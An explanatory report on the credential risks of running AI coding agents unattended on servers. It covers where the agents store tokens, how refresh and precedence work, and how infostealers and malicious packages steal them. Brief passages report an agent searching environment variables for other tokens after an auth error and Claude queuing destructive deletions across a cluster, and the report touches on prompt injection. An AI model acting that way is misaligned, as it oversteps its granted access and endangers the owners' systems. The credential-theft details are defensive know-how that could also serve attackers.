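# Risks of running AI coding agents on servers with long-lived tokens and subscription accounts

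## What does it mean to run a coding agent unattended on a server?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a task described in ordinary language. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which both run from the command line. A developer can run an agent on a laptop and watch it work, or leave it running unattended on a server, with nobody present to approve or stop its individual actions. The agent needs credentials, which are secrets that grant access to a service, and these must keep working while the owner is asleep or busy. Most of the risk comes from combining a program that acts alone with secrets that stay valid for a long time.

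### An ordinary set-up

The owner usually starts by renting a small Linux server, or VPS (virtual private server). *How to Run Claude Code on a VPS (2026)*, a guide on a personal website, puts the price at about $6 a month and the setup time at 15 to 20 minutes. The owner creates the server, tightens its security settings, installs the agent, logs in, and starts the agent inside tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session running after the owner disconnects. A cheap server is enough because the language model does not run on it. According to the hosting company rdp.sh, the model runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's computers, while the rented server runs the agent program, stores the code, runs the tests and sends requests to the provider.

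The owner normally logs in only once. With Claude Code, as Anthropic described it in November 2026, the owner can copy a web address from the terminal, open it in a browser, sign in, and paste a code into the terminal. The agent then saves a credential in a file in the owner's home directory on the server. Later runs read that file, so the owner doesn't have to sign in again until the login expires.

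From then on, other events can start the work. Both products have a non-interactive mode, in which a single command gives the agent a task as text, the agent works until it finishes, and the program prints the result and exits. A timer on the server can run that command every night. A chat message can also start work. MindStudio's *How to Run Claude Code on a VPS with Telegram Mobile Access* describes an owner sending new instructions to the server from a phone.

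A change to the code can also start a job, usually on a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests code when it changes. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* (as of June 2026) contains a complete example that needs no human input between the failed test and the proposed fix. When the automatic tests fail, the runner fetches the failing version of the code and installs its dependencies. Codex then reproduces the failure, makes the smallest change that lets the tests pass, and runs them again. A separate job turns the result into a pull request, a proposed change that a person can review before merging it.

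### Why people run agents this way

The simplest reason to run a coding agent unattended is that it can work overnight. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. At the software company Gusto, unattended jobs compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira. Anthropic published these stories to promote a feature of Claude Code, so they show why people run agents unattended but not how often such runs fail.

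Price is another reason to use a subscription. A subscription has a flat monthly price, whereas the cost of using an API key, described below, rises with the amount of work the agent does. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* (as of November 2026) lists a $100-a-month plan that includes Claude Code, with a five-hour usage limit and weekly limits. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (October 2026) says that scripted runs count against the same limits when the owner has signed in with a plan.

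For an agent that works many hours a day, the saving can be large. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic announcement that one customer running Claude Code around the clock had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Anthropic introduced weekly limits in response, and Engadget's *Anthropic is rate limiting Claude Code* reports that the company also suspected some users of sharing or reselling accounts. A subscription therefore gives a predictable bill and a capped amount of work. Whether the providers' terms permit this use is a separate question.

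Some features also require a subscription. *Claude Code on a VPS*, from the newsletter Product Compass, whose author sells a related product, recommends Anthropic's Remote Control for steering a server's agent from a phone. It notes that Remote Control needs a subscription login and does not accept an API key. An owner who uses it therefore has to leave a full login on the server.

### Why the usual login does not fit

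Both agents were designed to sign users in through a browser on the same machine. OpenAI's *Authentication* (as of May 2026) describes how Codex opens a browser window, the user signs in, and the browser passes a token back to Codex through "localhost", an address that means "this computer". A rented server normally has no browser. If the owner opens the login page on a laptop instead, localhost refers to the laptop, so the token doesn't reach the agent on the server.

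OpenAI offers several ways around this. It prefers a device code, where the owner opens a link on any computer, signs in and types a one-time code that the server has displayed. The owner can also route the laptop's localhost address to the server, or log in on the laptop and copy the saved login file across. Copying works because the file contains the access tokens, so OpenAI tells users to treat it like a password.

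Logins can also expire. Claude Code displays a warning at startup when a login has three days or less left, but this helps only if someone sees it. According to Anthropic, a background session whose login expires stops making progress until someone signs in again. An owner who wants jobs to run for months without signing in again therefore has good reason to choose a long-lived credential.

### API keys, subscription logins and long-lived tokens

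An API key is a fixed secret that a developer creates in an account with the provider. The provider bills that account by usage. The key works without a browser on the server and does not have to be renewed every few hours or days. OpenAI recommends API keys as the default for automated work.

A subscription login comes from signing in with a paid personal or team plan. It uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a person without holding that person's password. The program receives two strings, an access token and a refresh token. It sends the access token with each request, and this token usually expires soon. It uses the refresh token only to obtain new access tokens. The sample response in *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) includes a refresh token and an access token that lasts one hour.

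Because the agent refreshes its own access tokens, a login can last much longer than any single token. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* (as of May 2026) describes a procedure that relies on this. The owner logs in once on a trusted machine and copies the login file to the runner. Codex renews the tokens during ordinary runs, and the runner keeps the renewed file for the next job. If real jobs are rare, a small weekly job is usually enough to keep the login valid. OpenAI does not promise that the login will last forever, and it restricts the procedure to trusted private machines.

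A long-lived token is valid for months or longer and lets a machine authenticate without a browser login. Claude Code can generate one that lasts a year. The owner approves it once in a browser and copies it from the terminal to the server. The agent's usage then counts against the owner's subscription. OpenAI's *Access tokens* (as of May 2026) describes a credential for the same kind of work, suitable for scripts, scheduled jobs and CI runners. Only business and enterprise customers can create one, and it carries the identity of the user who created it.

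OAuth access tokens of this kind are normally bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Suppose that Ana's server holds the token "blue-42" (real tokens are much longer). The agent sends "blue-42" with a request, the provider matches it to Ana's account, and the model answers at Ana's expense. If a stranger copies "blue-42" from the server and sends it from another country, the provider matches it to Ana's account in the same way. Ana's password and the code on her phone do not protect her, because she supplied them at login and the provider now accepts the token in their place. A provider may also watch for odd locations or unusual traffic, but the bearer scheme does not require it. An ordinary API key has the same weakness.

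Scope and revocation limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. A token's scope is the set of actions it permits, and under the standard, a service should refuse any request beyond that scope. Revoking a token means cancelling it before it expires, after which the service should reject it as invalid.

### The model credential and the work credentials

All the credentials described so far let the agent call the AI provider. The one a server uses is its model credential. The agent can usually also reach work credentials, which are other secrets on the same machine, such as a key for uploading code to GitHub, the keys to a cloud account or a database password. These come from other companies or the owner's own systems, so the AI provider cannot revoke them.

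The two kinds of credential expose the owner to different losses. Someone who steals a model credential can at least run the model at the owner's expense. With a work credential, they might alter a product's source code or delete its customer records. Cancelling the model credential after a break-in does not revoke a GitHub key stored on the same server.

On an ordinary server, little separates the agent from the credentials stored there. The agent runs under a user account and can generally read whatever that account can read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes an agent that hit an authentication error during a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens to try. (An environment variable is a named value that the system passes to programs when it starts them, and it often holds a secret.) Other programs may also be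 able to read the agent's own credentials. OpenAI warns against making an API key available to a whole CI job, because build scripts, tests and installed packages in that job could read it.

OpenAI's example for handling failed tests shows one way to keep secrets apart. One job runs Codex with read-only access to the code repository, and a separate job opens the pull request with write access but without the API key. This reduces the blast radius, which is everything an attacker or a mistaken agent can affect once one credential or machine is compromised. On a $6 server with every secret in one home directory, a break-in exposes all the services those secrets open.

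### What changes when nobody is present

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. During an unattended run, nobody is there to answer. As of November 2026, non-interactive runs start in this mode and deny any action that would need approval, so the owner has to decide in advance what the agent may do. The owner can list the permitted tools or use auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those that look harmful. The owner can also skip the prompts altogether, but as of June 2026 Anthropic advises this only inside containers or virtual machines where the agent cannot cause damage.

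Codex starts non-interactive runs in a read-only sandbox, which prevents the agent from changing files, so the owner must loosen it for any job that edits code. A single flag removes both the approvals and the sandbox. OpenAI's *Command line options* (as of May 2026) reserves that flag for environments that the owner has secured by other means.

Besides omitting permission prompts, a non-interactive Claude Code run does not ask whether the owner trusts the folder it starts in, according to Anthropic (as of September 2026). It also runs hooks (commands specified in the project's own settings), even in a folder the owner has never trusted, unless the owner chooses a stripped-down "bare" mode.

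Removing the person who approves an agent's actions may take away less protection than one would expect, at least at the level of single prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions where one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects, but a person who approves prompts for hours is still a weak safeguard.

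Besides answering prompts, a person at the terminal helps direct the work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They can also notice that a run has gone wrong and stop it. Without someone watching, an error continues until the task ends or an automatic limit stops it. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, but on a server with the checks switched off, Claude Code's permission system would not have stopped them.

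The lack of a person watching also helps an attacker who uses prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. The text might be in a web page, a bug report or a file in the repository. A developer watching the screen might notice that the agent is no longer doing its assigned task.

Token theft may also go unnoticed. The original bearer token still works after someone copies it, so the nightly jobs finish as before and the server looks healthy. With an API key, the thief's usage eventually appears on the bill, but with a flat-price subscription it uses up the allowance, and the first sign may be a job that stops early because the account has reached its limit. Someone using the agent every day would probably run into that limit and wonder why. If the only record is a log file that nobody reads, the theft could continue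 for weeks.

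## Which credentials sit on the server, and what does each allow?

What a thief can do with a copied credential, and for how long, depends on its type. Each coding agent accepts several types, which differ in where the agent stores them, how long they last, what they permit and whose account is billed. A server often holds more than one type, sometimes including one the owner has forgotten.

### Claude Code

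The command `claude setup-token` creates a one-year token for Claude Code and requires a paid plan. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic, the command prints the token but does not save it, so the owner has to set it as the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN` on the machine that will use it.

The token permits only model requests. It cannot start a Remote Control session or load the connectors to outside services that the owner has set up on claude.ai. Tools that the owner has configured on the server itself still work, so the limit applies only to the token's access at Anthropic, not to the work credentials on the machine.

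On Linux, Claude Code stores an ordinary login in `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, in the user's home directory, and gives the file mode 0600 so that only that user account can read or change it. On a Mac, Claude Code uses the system's encrypted Keychain, but it falls back to the same file if the Keychain rejects the write, which can happen when someone logs in remotely over SSH while the Keychain is locked. A Mac used as an unattended server may therefore keep its login in a file even though the owner expects it to be in the Keychain.

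This login allows more than the one-year token, including Remote Control and the claude.ai connectors. Anthropic states no fixed lifetime for it, and Claude Code refreshes it for as long as possible.

API keys come from the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers and companies that pay by usage. The owner can put a key in the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, or let Claude Code create and store one during a Console login. Anthropic now labels the second method "legacy" and instead recommends a Console sign-in that stores a renewable OAuth login. The recommended sign-in leaves no permanent key on the machine, but an unattended job can stop if a renewal fails.

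An administrator can require claude.ai logins to belong to the company's organization, and Claude Code checks this during an ordinary login. But as of November 2026, `claude setup-token` skips this check, so a developer can create a one-year token in a different organization.

### Codex

Codex keeps its login in a plaintext file, `~/.codex/auth.json`, or in the operating system's credential store. OpenAI describes a setting (as of May 2026) that uses the credential store when one is available and the file otherwise. A small rented server usually has no credential store, so Codex saves the login in the file.

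For a ChatGPT login, `auth.json` holds an access token, a refresh token, an identity token (a record of who signed in) and the time of the last refresh. If the last refresh was more than about eight days ago, Codex refreshes the tokens before continuing the run. It also tries a refresh when OpenAI rejects a request as unauthorized. OpenAI describes the eight-day interval as the open-source client's behaviour in May 2026, so a later release could change it.

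OpenAI's business and enterprise customers can create workspace access tokens, which work only for Codex running on the customer's own machines. Other calls to OpenAI's models need an API key. As of May 2026, OpenAI suggests token lifetimes of 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, but also allows custom lifetimes as short as one day and offers "No expiration". A new token is displayed only once, and jobs that use it appear under its creator's name in the company's records.

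Codex can use an access token without saving it to disk if a script puts the token in the variable `CODEX_ACCESS_TOKEN`. If the owner logs in with the token instead, Codex writes a credential to its own storage on the disk, where it remains after the job ends.

According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual* (as of June 2026), an API key gives no access to cloud features such as automatic code review on GitHub, and key users get some new models later. Every ChatGPT plan included Codex at that time, with Plus at $20 a month and Pro from $100. Work done through a business ChatGPT login follows the workspace's rules on how long OpenAI keeps data, while work done with a key follows the API account's settings.

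### GitHub Copilot, Google's tools and Cursor

GitHub Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub's coding assistant, normally stores its login token in the operating system's keychain. On a Linux server without a keychain, GitHub says, the program asks whether to store the token in plaintext in `~/.copilot/config.json`. For automated work, GitHub recommends supplying a token through an environment variable. This can be a fine-grained personal access token, whose creator selects each permission separately, and it must have the "Copilot Requests" permission. GitHub's *Command-line commands* says that Copilot CLI rejects the older "classic" personal access tokens.

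If Copilot CLI finds no other credential, it uses the token from GitHub CLI, a separate program for managing repositories and pull requests. That token can usually also read and change the owner's code, so anyone who copies it gets access to both the model and the code. Giving Copilot CLI a fine-grained token with only the Copilot permission avoids this.

Jobs that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, no longer need a stored token for Copilot. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot CLI can use the token built into each Actions workflow. If an organization owns the repository, the organization pays for this use. GitHub no longer attributes the cost to a user, so the organization's budgets for individual users do not apply. It has to limit spending in other ways, such as a cap on each session.

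Signing in to Gemini CLI with a personal Google account stopped working on June 18, 2026 for free users and for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, although Google's *Gemini CLI authentication setup* recommends this method. Gemini CLI remains available to organizations with a Standard or Enterprise licence and to holders of paid API keys, according to Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026). An individual who wants to keep running it on a server therefore needs a paid key.

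The owner can store that key in an environment variable or in a settings file named `.env`. Gemini CLI searches for this file from the current folder upwards, then in the home directory, and reads only the first one it finds. Two nightly jobs that start in different folders on the same server can therefore use different keys and bill different accounts.

Antigravity CLI is the successor for individuals. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* lists two ways to log in, with a Google account or through a Google Cloud project. According to Real Python's *Antigravity CLI*, the program saves its access token in the operating system's keyring (also called a keychain) and prints a login URL when the user connects over SSH.

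Logins may not persist on a server without a keyring. In the forum thread *Antigravity CLI (agy) fails to persist authentication state in WSL 2 environment*, several people running Linux inside Windows report that they could not stay logged in or got stuck while signing in. One of them solved it by installing a keyring and having the system unlock it with an empty password whenever a terminal opens. That keyring gives little more protection than a plaintext file, since no secret is needed to open it. The thread covers only a few users of one kind of system, but any unattended server has the same problem because nobody is there to type the password that an encrypted store needs.

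Cursor's command-line agent accepts a browser login or an API key. Cursor says the program stores the login "securely" on the local machine, but doesn't say where or how long it lasts. For scripts and CI runners, it recommends putting a key in the environment variable `CURSOR_API_KEY`. Users can also type the key as part of the command, but this is less safe on a shared machine because Linux normally lets every user see the full commands others are running.

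### The credentials compared

The Claude Code entries are as of November 2026, and the Codex entries are as of May and June 2026. "Not stated" means the provider's login documentation gives no figure or method.

| Credential | Where it is stored | Lifetime | What it permits | Who pays | How it renews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code one-year token | Wherever the owner puts it | One year | Model requests only | Owner's Claude plan | Owner creates a new one |
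| Claude Code login | `~/.claude/.credentials.json` on Linux | Not stated | Model requests, Remote Control, connectors | Owner's Claude plan | Automatic refresh, then a new login |
| Anthropic API key | Environment variable or Claude Code's storage | Not stated | Claude API access | Console account, by usage | Owner replaces it |
| Codex login | `~/.codex/auth.json` or credential store | No guaranteed length; refresh after about 8 days | Codex under the user's ChatGPT account | ChatGPT plan | Automatic refresh, then a new login |
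| Codex access token | Secret manager, environment variable or Codex storage | One day or longer, or no expiration | Codex on the customer's machines, as its creator | ChatGPT workspace | Owner creates a new one |
| OpenAI API key | Environment variable or Codex storage | Not stated | OpenAI API access | Developer account, by usage | Owner replaces it |
| Copilot CLI login | Keychain or `~/.copilot/config.json` | Depends on account and organization settings | Copilot under the user's GitHub account | User's or organization's Copilot plan | Not stated |
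| Fine-grained GitHub token | Environment variable | Depends on how the user created it | Copilot requests, plus any other permission selected | User's or organization's Copilot plan | Owner creates a new one |
| Gemini API key | Environment variable or `.env` file | Not stated | Gemini models | Account behind the key | Owner replaces it |
| Antigravity CLI login | Operating system's keyring | Not stated | Antigravity under the user's Google account | User's Google account or plan | Not stated |
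| Cursor API key | Environment variable | Not stated | Cursor's agent under the user's account | User's Cursor account | Owner replaces it |

### How refresh works, and why two machines lock each other out

A refresh replaces the access token, and in Codex's case it can replace the refresh token too. OpenAI calls this rotating the token. It causes no trouble while only one machine holds the login, but it breaks any other copy. Suppose that Ana logs in to Codex on her laptop and copies `auth.json` to her server:

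1. Both machines now hold access token A1 and refresh token R1. Both send A1 with their requests, and both work.
2. Nine days later, a nightly job starts on the server. Codex finds that the last refresh is more than eight days old and sends R1 to OpenAI.
3. OpenAI accepts R1 and returns a new pair, A2 and R2. From then on it no longer accepts R1. Codex writes the new pair to the server's file.
4. In the morning Ana opens Codex on her laptop, where the file still holds A1 and R1. Codex tries to refresh with R1, OpenAI refuses, and Ana has to sign in again.

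If the laptop had refreshed first, the server would have been locked out, and the nightly jobs would have failed until Ana noticed. Copying the laptop's new file to the server would get the jobs running again. But the two machines would again share a refresh token, and the same failure would follow about a week later, so Ana needs a separate login for each machine.

OpenAI says to use one `auth.json` per machine or per series of jobs that run strictly one after another. Two simultaneous jobs can conflict even on a single server, because both may read R1 before either has written R2. OpenAI's general login instructions suggest copying the file to a server but don't include a warning to stop using the laptop's copy, so a reader who follows only those instructions could easily run into the conflict.

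Temporary CI runners can fail in a similar way. They lose their files after each job, so each job has to fetch `auth.json` from secure storage at the start and save the refreshed version at the end. If the save fails, or if every job starts from the file the owner first uploaded, the next job gets a refresh token that OpenAI has already replaced. To avoid this on a permanent runner, OpenAI's sample script installs the original file only if no file exists yet.

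A thief who copies `auth.json` is in the same position as Ana's second machine. If Ana's server refreshes first, the thief's refresh token should stop working, though how soon the stolen access token also stops working depends on the provider. If the thief refreshes first, Ana's server gets locked out. She might assume her own machines are in conflict and log in again without checking for a break-in. An unexplained lockout is worth investigating when the server has its own separate login.

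API keys and Claude Code's one-year token do not change when used, so the owner can put the same string on five servers without being locked out of any. The drawback is that a thief can also use a stolen copy without causing a lockout. Anthropic documents automatic refresh for Claude Code's ordinary login but no rule about copied files, so it would be unwise to assume that copies are safe.

### Which credential does the agent actually use?

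When a server holds several credentials, the agent follows a fixed order and uses the first one it finds. As of November 2026, Anthropic gives this order for Claude Code:

1. credentials for a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, if the owner has switched that provider on;
2. the variable `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN`, meant for companies that send requests through their own gateway;
3. the variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`;
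4. the output of a key-helper script, which fetches a key when Claude Code needs one;
5. the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN`, which holds the one-year token;
6. Anthropic profiles and workload identity federation, in which a server proves its own identity instead of storing a key;
7. the ordinary subscription login.

(A sign-in through a company's own Claude gateway outranks all seven, and some profiles rank below the ordinary login.)

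An API key therefore outranks both kinds of subscription credential. Suppose that in March Ana tried Claude Code with an API key and saved the key in a settings file on her server, which both her terminal and her nightly script load. In June she buys a $100-a-month plan, creates a one-year token and adds it to the same file, but forgets to delete the key. That night the script starts Claude Code in non-interactive mode. Claude Code finds no cloud provider and no `ANTHROPIC_AUTH_TOKEN`, then finds `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and uses it before reaching the new token. If each night's work costs $8 at API rates, Ana pays $240 over 30 nights on top of a subscription that the job does not use.

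In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts Ana once to choose whether to use the API key, then saves her answer. If she declines, the session uses her subscription, and the `/status` command shows it as the active credential. Non-interactive runs skip the prompt and always use the key when it is present, so the nightly job can bill a different account from the one she sees in `/status`. Removing the variable that holds the key from the job's environment prevents this.

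A forgotten key can also stop the agent from working. If the key belongs to an organization that Anthropic has disabled, Claude Code still uses it and the requests fail, even though the subscription on the same server is active.

If Ana signs in again to fix a login problem while the one-year token is set, Claude Code uses the new login for that session only. Later sessions go back to the token, which takes precedence until she removes the variable. "Bare" mode, which skips a project's own hooks, does not read the one-year token. It needs an API key or a key-helper script, so an owner who uses it to guard against an untrusted project's hooks gives up the flat subscription price for those runs.

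Other agents also give some credentials priority over others. Copilot CLI checks `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN`, `GH_TOKEN` and `GITHUB_TOKEN`, in that order, before its stored login. Other GitHub tools also use the last two variables, and GitHub warns that either one "silently" overrides Copilot's stored login. In Codex, workload identity takes priority over API keys, access tokens and stored logins, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* (as of November 2026).

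### What file mode 0600 protects

File mode 0600 is a Linux permission setting. Its last three digits set access for the file's owner, its group and everyone else. Reading counts as 4 and writing as 2, so the 6 lets the owner do both, and the zeros give other accounts no access. When a program tries to open the file, Linux checks which user account the program runs under, not which program it is.

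This protects the login from other ordinary accounts on the same machine. If Ana's server also runs a public website under its own account, an attacker who takes over the website cannot open `~/.claude/.credentials.json`. The attacker would first need access to Ana's account or to root, the administrator account, which can read every file.

Mode 0600 does not protect the file from anything that runs as Ana. That normally includes the agent and every command, test or build script it starts, unless a sandbox or another barrier blocks them. The setting therefore adds little protection on an ordinary server with one user account and everything in its home directory. File permissions also do not encrypt the file, so anyone who obtains a backup or a copy of an unencrypted disk can read the login.

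Moving the secret into an environment variable does not solve this. Google warns that any program started from a terminal can read the keys that the terminal has loaded. Many owners also set the variable in a startup file such as `~/.bashrc` so that it survives a restart. On many Linux systems, other accounts can read that file by default unless the home directory's permissions block them. Claude Code does not save the one-year token, so it does not set mode 0600 on the file where the owner puts it. An owner who pastes the token into a startup file may therefore protect it less well than Claude Code protects an ordinary login.

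A keyring encrypts the secret on disk, so a stolen backup is much less useful as long as the keyring has a real password. But while the keyring is unlocked, other programs in the same user's session can generally request its contents, and an unattended agent needs it unlocked whenever a job might start.

### A one-year token or a shorter login?

An owner who runs Claude Code on a subscription has to choose between a one-year token, which permits little, and a login file, which expires sooner but permits more. Someone who steals the token can use up the owner's allowance, possibly for many months. A thief with the login file may also be able to reach the services connected to the owner's claude.ai account, which could hold private documents or messages.

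For a job that only needs the model, the one-year token is a better choice than the shorter-lived login because its narrow scope limits what a thief can do from the start. A thief might copy documents within minutes, so an expiry date a few weeks away would do little to prevent that. The login may also last longer than a few weeks, because Claude Code can refresh it and Anthropic does not say for how long.

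The long lifetime matters more when the harm builds up slowly, as when a thief uses a little of Ana's allowance each night. Anthropic documents no shorter-lived version of this token. Ana can replace it every month or two, but a copy of the old token remains a risk until it expires or she manages to cancel it.

The narrow scope also protects her only if the wider login is not on the same server. Many owners log in normally while setting up the machine and create the one-year token later. Claude Code then uses the token because it takes precedence, but the login file stays in the home directory, where it can still be read. Ana should log out on the server before she relies on the token. An owner who needs Remote Control has to stay logged in and accept the risk of the full login.

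OpenAI's business customers can avoid part of this trade-off by using a Codex access token, which can be limited to Codex and set to expire after 7 days. Someone then has to replace the token every week or the jobs stop. A token set to "No expiration" doesn't need replacing, but it leaves a secret on the server that works until someone cancels it. People with personal ChatGPT plans cannot create these tokens, so for unattended work they have to choose between a full login file and an API key billed by usage.

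## How do outsiders steal these credentials?

A thief can steal a model credential without interacting with the coding agent. The credential is usually a file, an environment variable or a signed-in browser session, and ordinary malware can copy any of them. In 2026 thieves also broke into companies that stored keys for their customers, and one attacker replaced an official extension with an altered copy. Attackers can also steer the agent itself into giving up secrets, which is a separate subject.

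### A working tool that copied the login

Codexui-android is an npm package that lets developers use Codex remotely through a web page. npm is a public registry of JavaScript packages. The program worked as advertised, but it also stole logins. In late spring 2026, Eriksen reported in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens* that it sent the user's entire `auth.json` to an outside server every time it started. Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells software security tools.

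The theft began only after the package had gained users. According to The Hacker News, the first release, version 0.1.72, appeared on April 10, 2026, and two days later somebody registered the domain that would receive the stolen logins. The package was harmless for about a month, until version 0.1.82 added the theft code. That code ran for roughly another month before Eriksen published his findings. The Hacker News says the delay probably served to build trust. That is plausible, but the early registration is weak evidence of a plan, because the author also used the domain's "anyclaw" name for Android apps and on an X profile.

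Reading the project's public code on GitHub would not have revealed the theft, because the theft code existed only in the package that the author built separately and uploaded to npm. npm does not require a package to match its public source code. The program's first line loaded the theft code before anything else ran. A developer watching the network traffic could have missed the theft too, since the receiving server's address began with "sentry", the name of an error-reporting service that the package also used. Inspecting the installed package was more likely to reveal it, because the package still contained a source map, a file that links built code to the original, with a comment about sending the tokens "always".

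Two Android apps, OpenClaw Codex Claude AI Agent and Codex, spread the same code. The first had more than 50,000 downloads and the second had more than 10,000. Eriksen notes that the first app looked clean in a scan before publication because it fetched codexui-android only when it ran. It requested the newest version, so users could receive the theft code without updating the app. The app ran the package in a sandbox, but users signed in to Codex inside the same sandbox, so the package could read their login.

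Eriksen puts the package's downloads at 27,000 a week, and The Hacker News puts them at more than 29,000. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because they include repeat and automated installations, some of them probably by the Android apps, and the code sent nothing unless it found Codex tokens. Nobody has published the number of stolen logins.

A single stolen copy of a refresh token stops working if Codex rotates the token, so Eriksen's warning that it "doesn't expire" and gives a thief indefinite access is too strong in that case. But codexui-android copied the file at every start, so while the owner kept using the package, the server also received the replacement tokens and rotation gave little protection.

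After Aikido contacted the author, a comment appeared saying the author had lost access to the npm account. The author then replaced it with a statement that they were investigating and had started to remove the affected functionality. They also said they had shared no credentials with third parties, but did not explain why the program needed the tokens or why only the npm build contained the code.

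The case matters for servers because a remote interface has to run where Codex is logged in, and people who leave Codex running on a server are the most likely to want one.

Attackers also steal agent files along with other data. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes an attack one month earlier in which a GitHub employee installed a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The attackers took Claude Code configurations, the contents of 1Password vaults and credentials for Amazon's cloud, and they copied 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

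### Infostealers on personal computers

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, browser sessions and credential files from a computer. It often arrives inside software that people choose to install, such as a pirated game. Criminals sort the stolen data into one folder per infected machine and sell the folders as "logs". Okta, which sells identity and login-security products, analysed a batch that appeared for free on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. The batch covered 5,871 machines, and the AI-related tokens Okta searched for came from 162 countries.

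Okta found 561 unique Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines, about 7% of the total. A session token is the string a browser keeps after login so the user doesn't have to sign in on every page. Like the tokens on a server, it generally works for whoever holds it. On the day of the release, 164 of the 561 had not expired. Okta does not report trying them, and some may no longer have worked because the owner had signed out or the owner's employer had blocked unfamiliar addresses.

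Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them issued by OpenAI. A thief can't read the contents of an encrypted token, but a server may still accept it if the thief sends it unchanged.

Working API keys were much rarer: Okta found 24, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, and none for Anthropic. The low number probably reflects whose computers were in the batch. Okta's example is a Windows 11 machine whose user downloaded a copy of *Hearts of Iron IV* with an infostealer inside, and most people who play games do not keep API keys. We can learn little from the count about how often thieves take keys from developers' machines or servers.

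Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens. That result depends on Google, whose tokens were on 4,144 machines. Google uses one sign-in for all its services, so the count includes people who had only opened Gmail. Okta also recommends its own product against session theft, which gives it a reason to present the problem as large. The Anthropic figures are more useful, though they could understate what criminals hold, because sellers give away batches like this one to attract paying subscribers.

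Anthropic has confirmed that thieves use such sessions. *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* (Kovacs) describes an email the company sent to affected customers in late August 2026. In it, Anthropic named general-purpose infostealers, including Vidar, Lumma and RedLine on Windows and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. Anthropic believed that someone had begun extracting Claude sessions from data this malware had already collected. Some customers had seen their usage limits appear to refill and then drain while they were not using Claude.

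Anthropic signed out the stolen sessions and removed saved payment methods from the accounts, but these steps could not remove malware from customers' computers. According to the notice to users, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*, any malware still on a machine could steal the next login in the same way.

Customers can struggle to tell what is using their allowance. OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers* relays TechCrunch's account of De Swardt, who had a $200-a-month plan. His usage rose from 45% to 55% of the allowance while he did no work and had no scheduled, cloud or local tasks running. He asked for an itemized list but did not get one. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong, suspended the account and cancelled his sessions and "server-side Claude Code tokens".

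Infostealers have also begun to look for coding agents by name. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reports on research by the security company Symantec. Earlier versions of Aoki took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. By October 15, 2026, the newest version also took:

- Claude Code's `.claude.json` file and the cookies of the Claude desktop app;
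- ChatGPT cookies and Codex's `config.toml` and `.env` files;
- tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant and Kiro;
- credentials for Amazon Web Services.

Coker's list does not include the agents' main login files, `~/.claude/.credentials.json` and `~/.codex/auth.json`. The gap is small, because the malware already looks in the neighbouring Codex files and its makers could easily add another file name. Symantec doesn't know who operates Aoki. Coker lists what the malware looks for but gives no number of victims, so the report doesn't show how often the thefts succeed.

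Fake installers are a particular danger to people setting up an agent. In early 2026, the security company Malwarebytes found that criminals had built fake Claude Code installation pages to distribute Amatera, an infostealer that takes browser cookies and session tokens. The pseudonymous author cyborghound cites these findings in writing about a hijacked Claude account.

### An altered copy of an official extension

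Developers who avoid unfamiliar software can still get malware through an official-looking channel. On October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that at most 5,000 users were affected.

The altered extension first collected details about the computer rather than the model credential. These included the computer's name, the username, the public network address and the names of environment variables, but not their values. An attacker can learn from the names alone which secrets a machine holds. The extension then tried to gain lasting access to the machine. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in over SSH, and tried to switch on the computer's SSH service and open a tunnel to the attacker's server.

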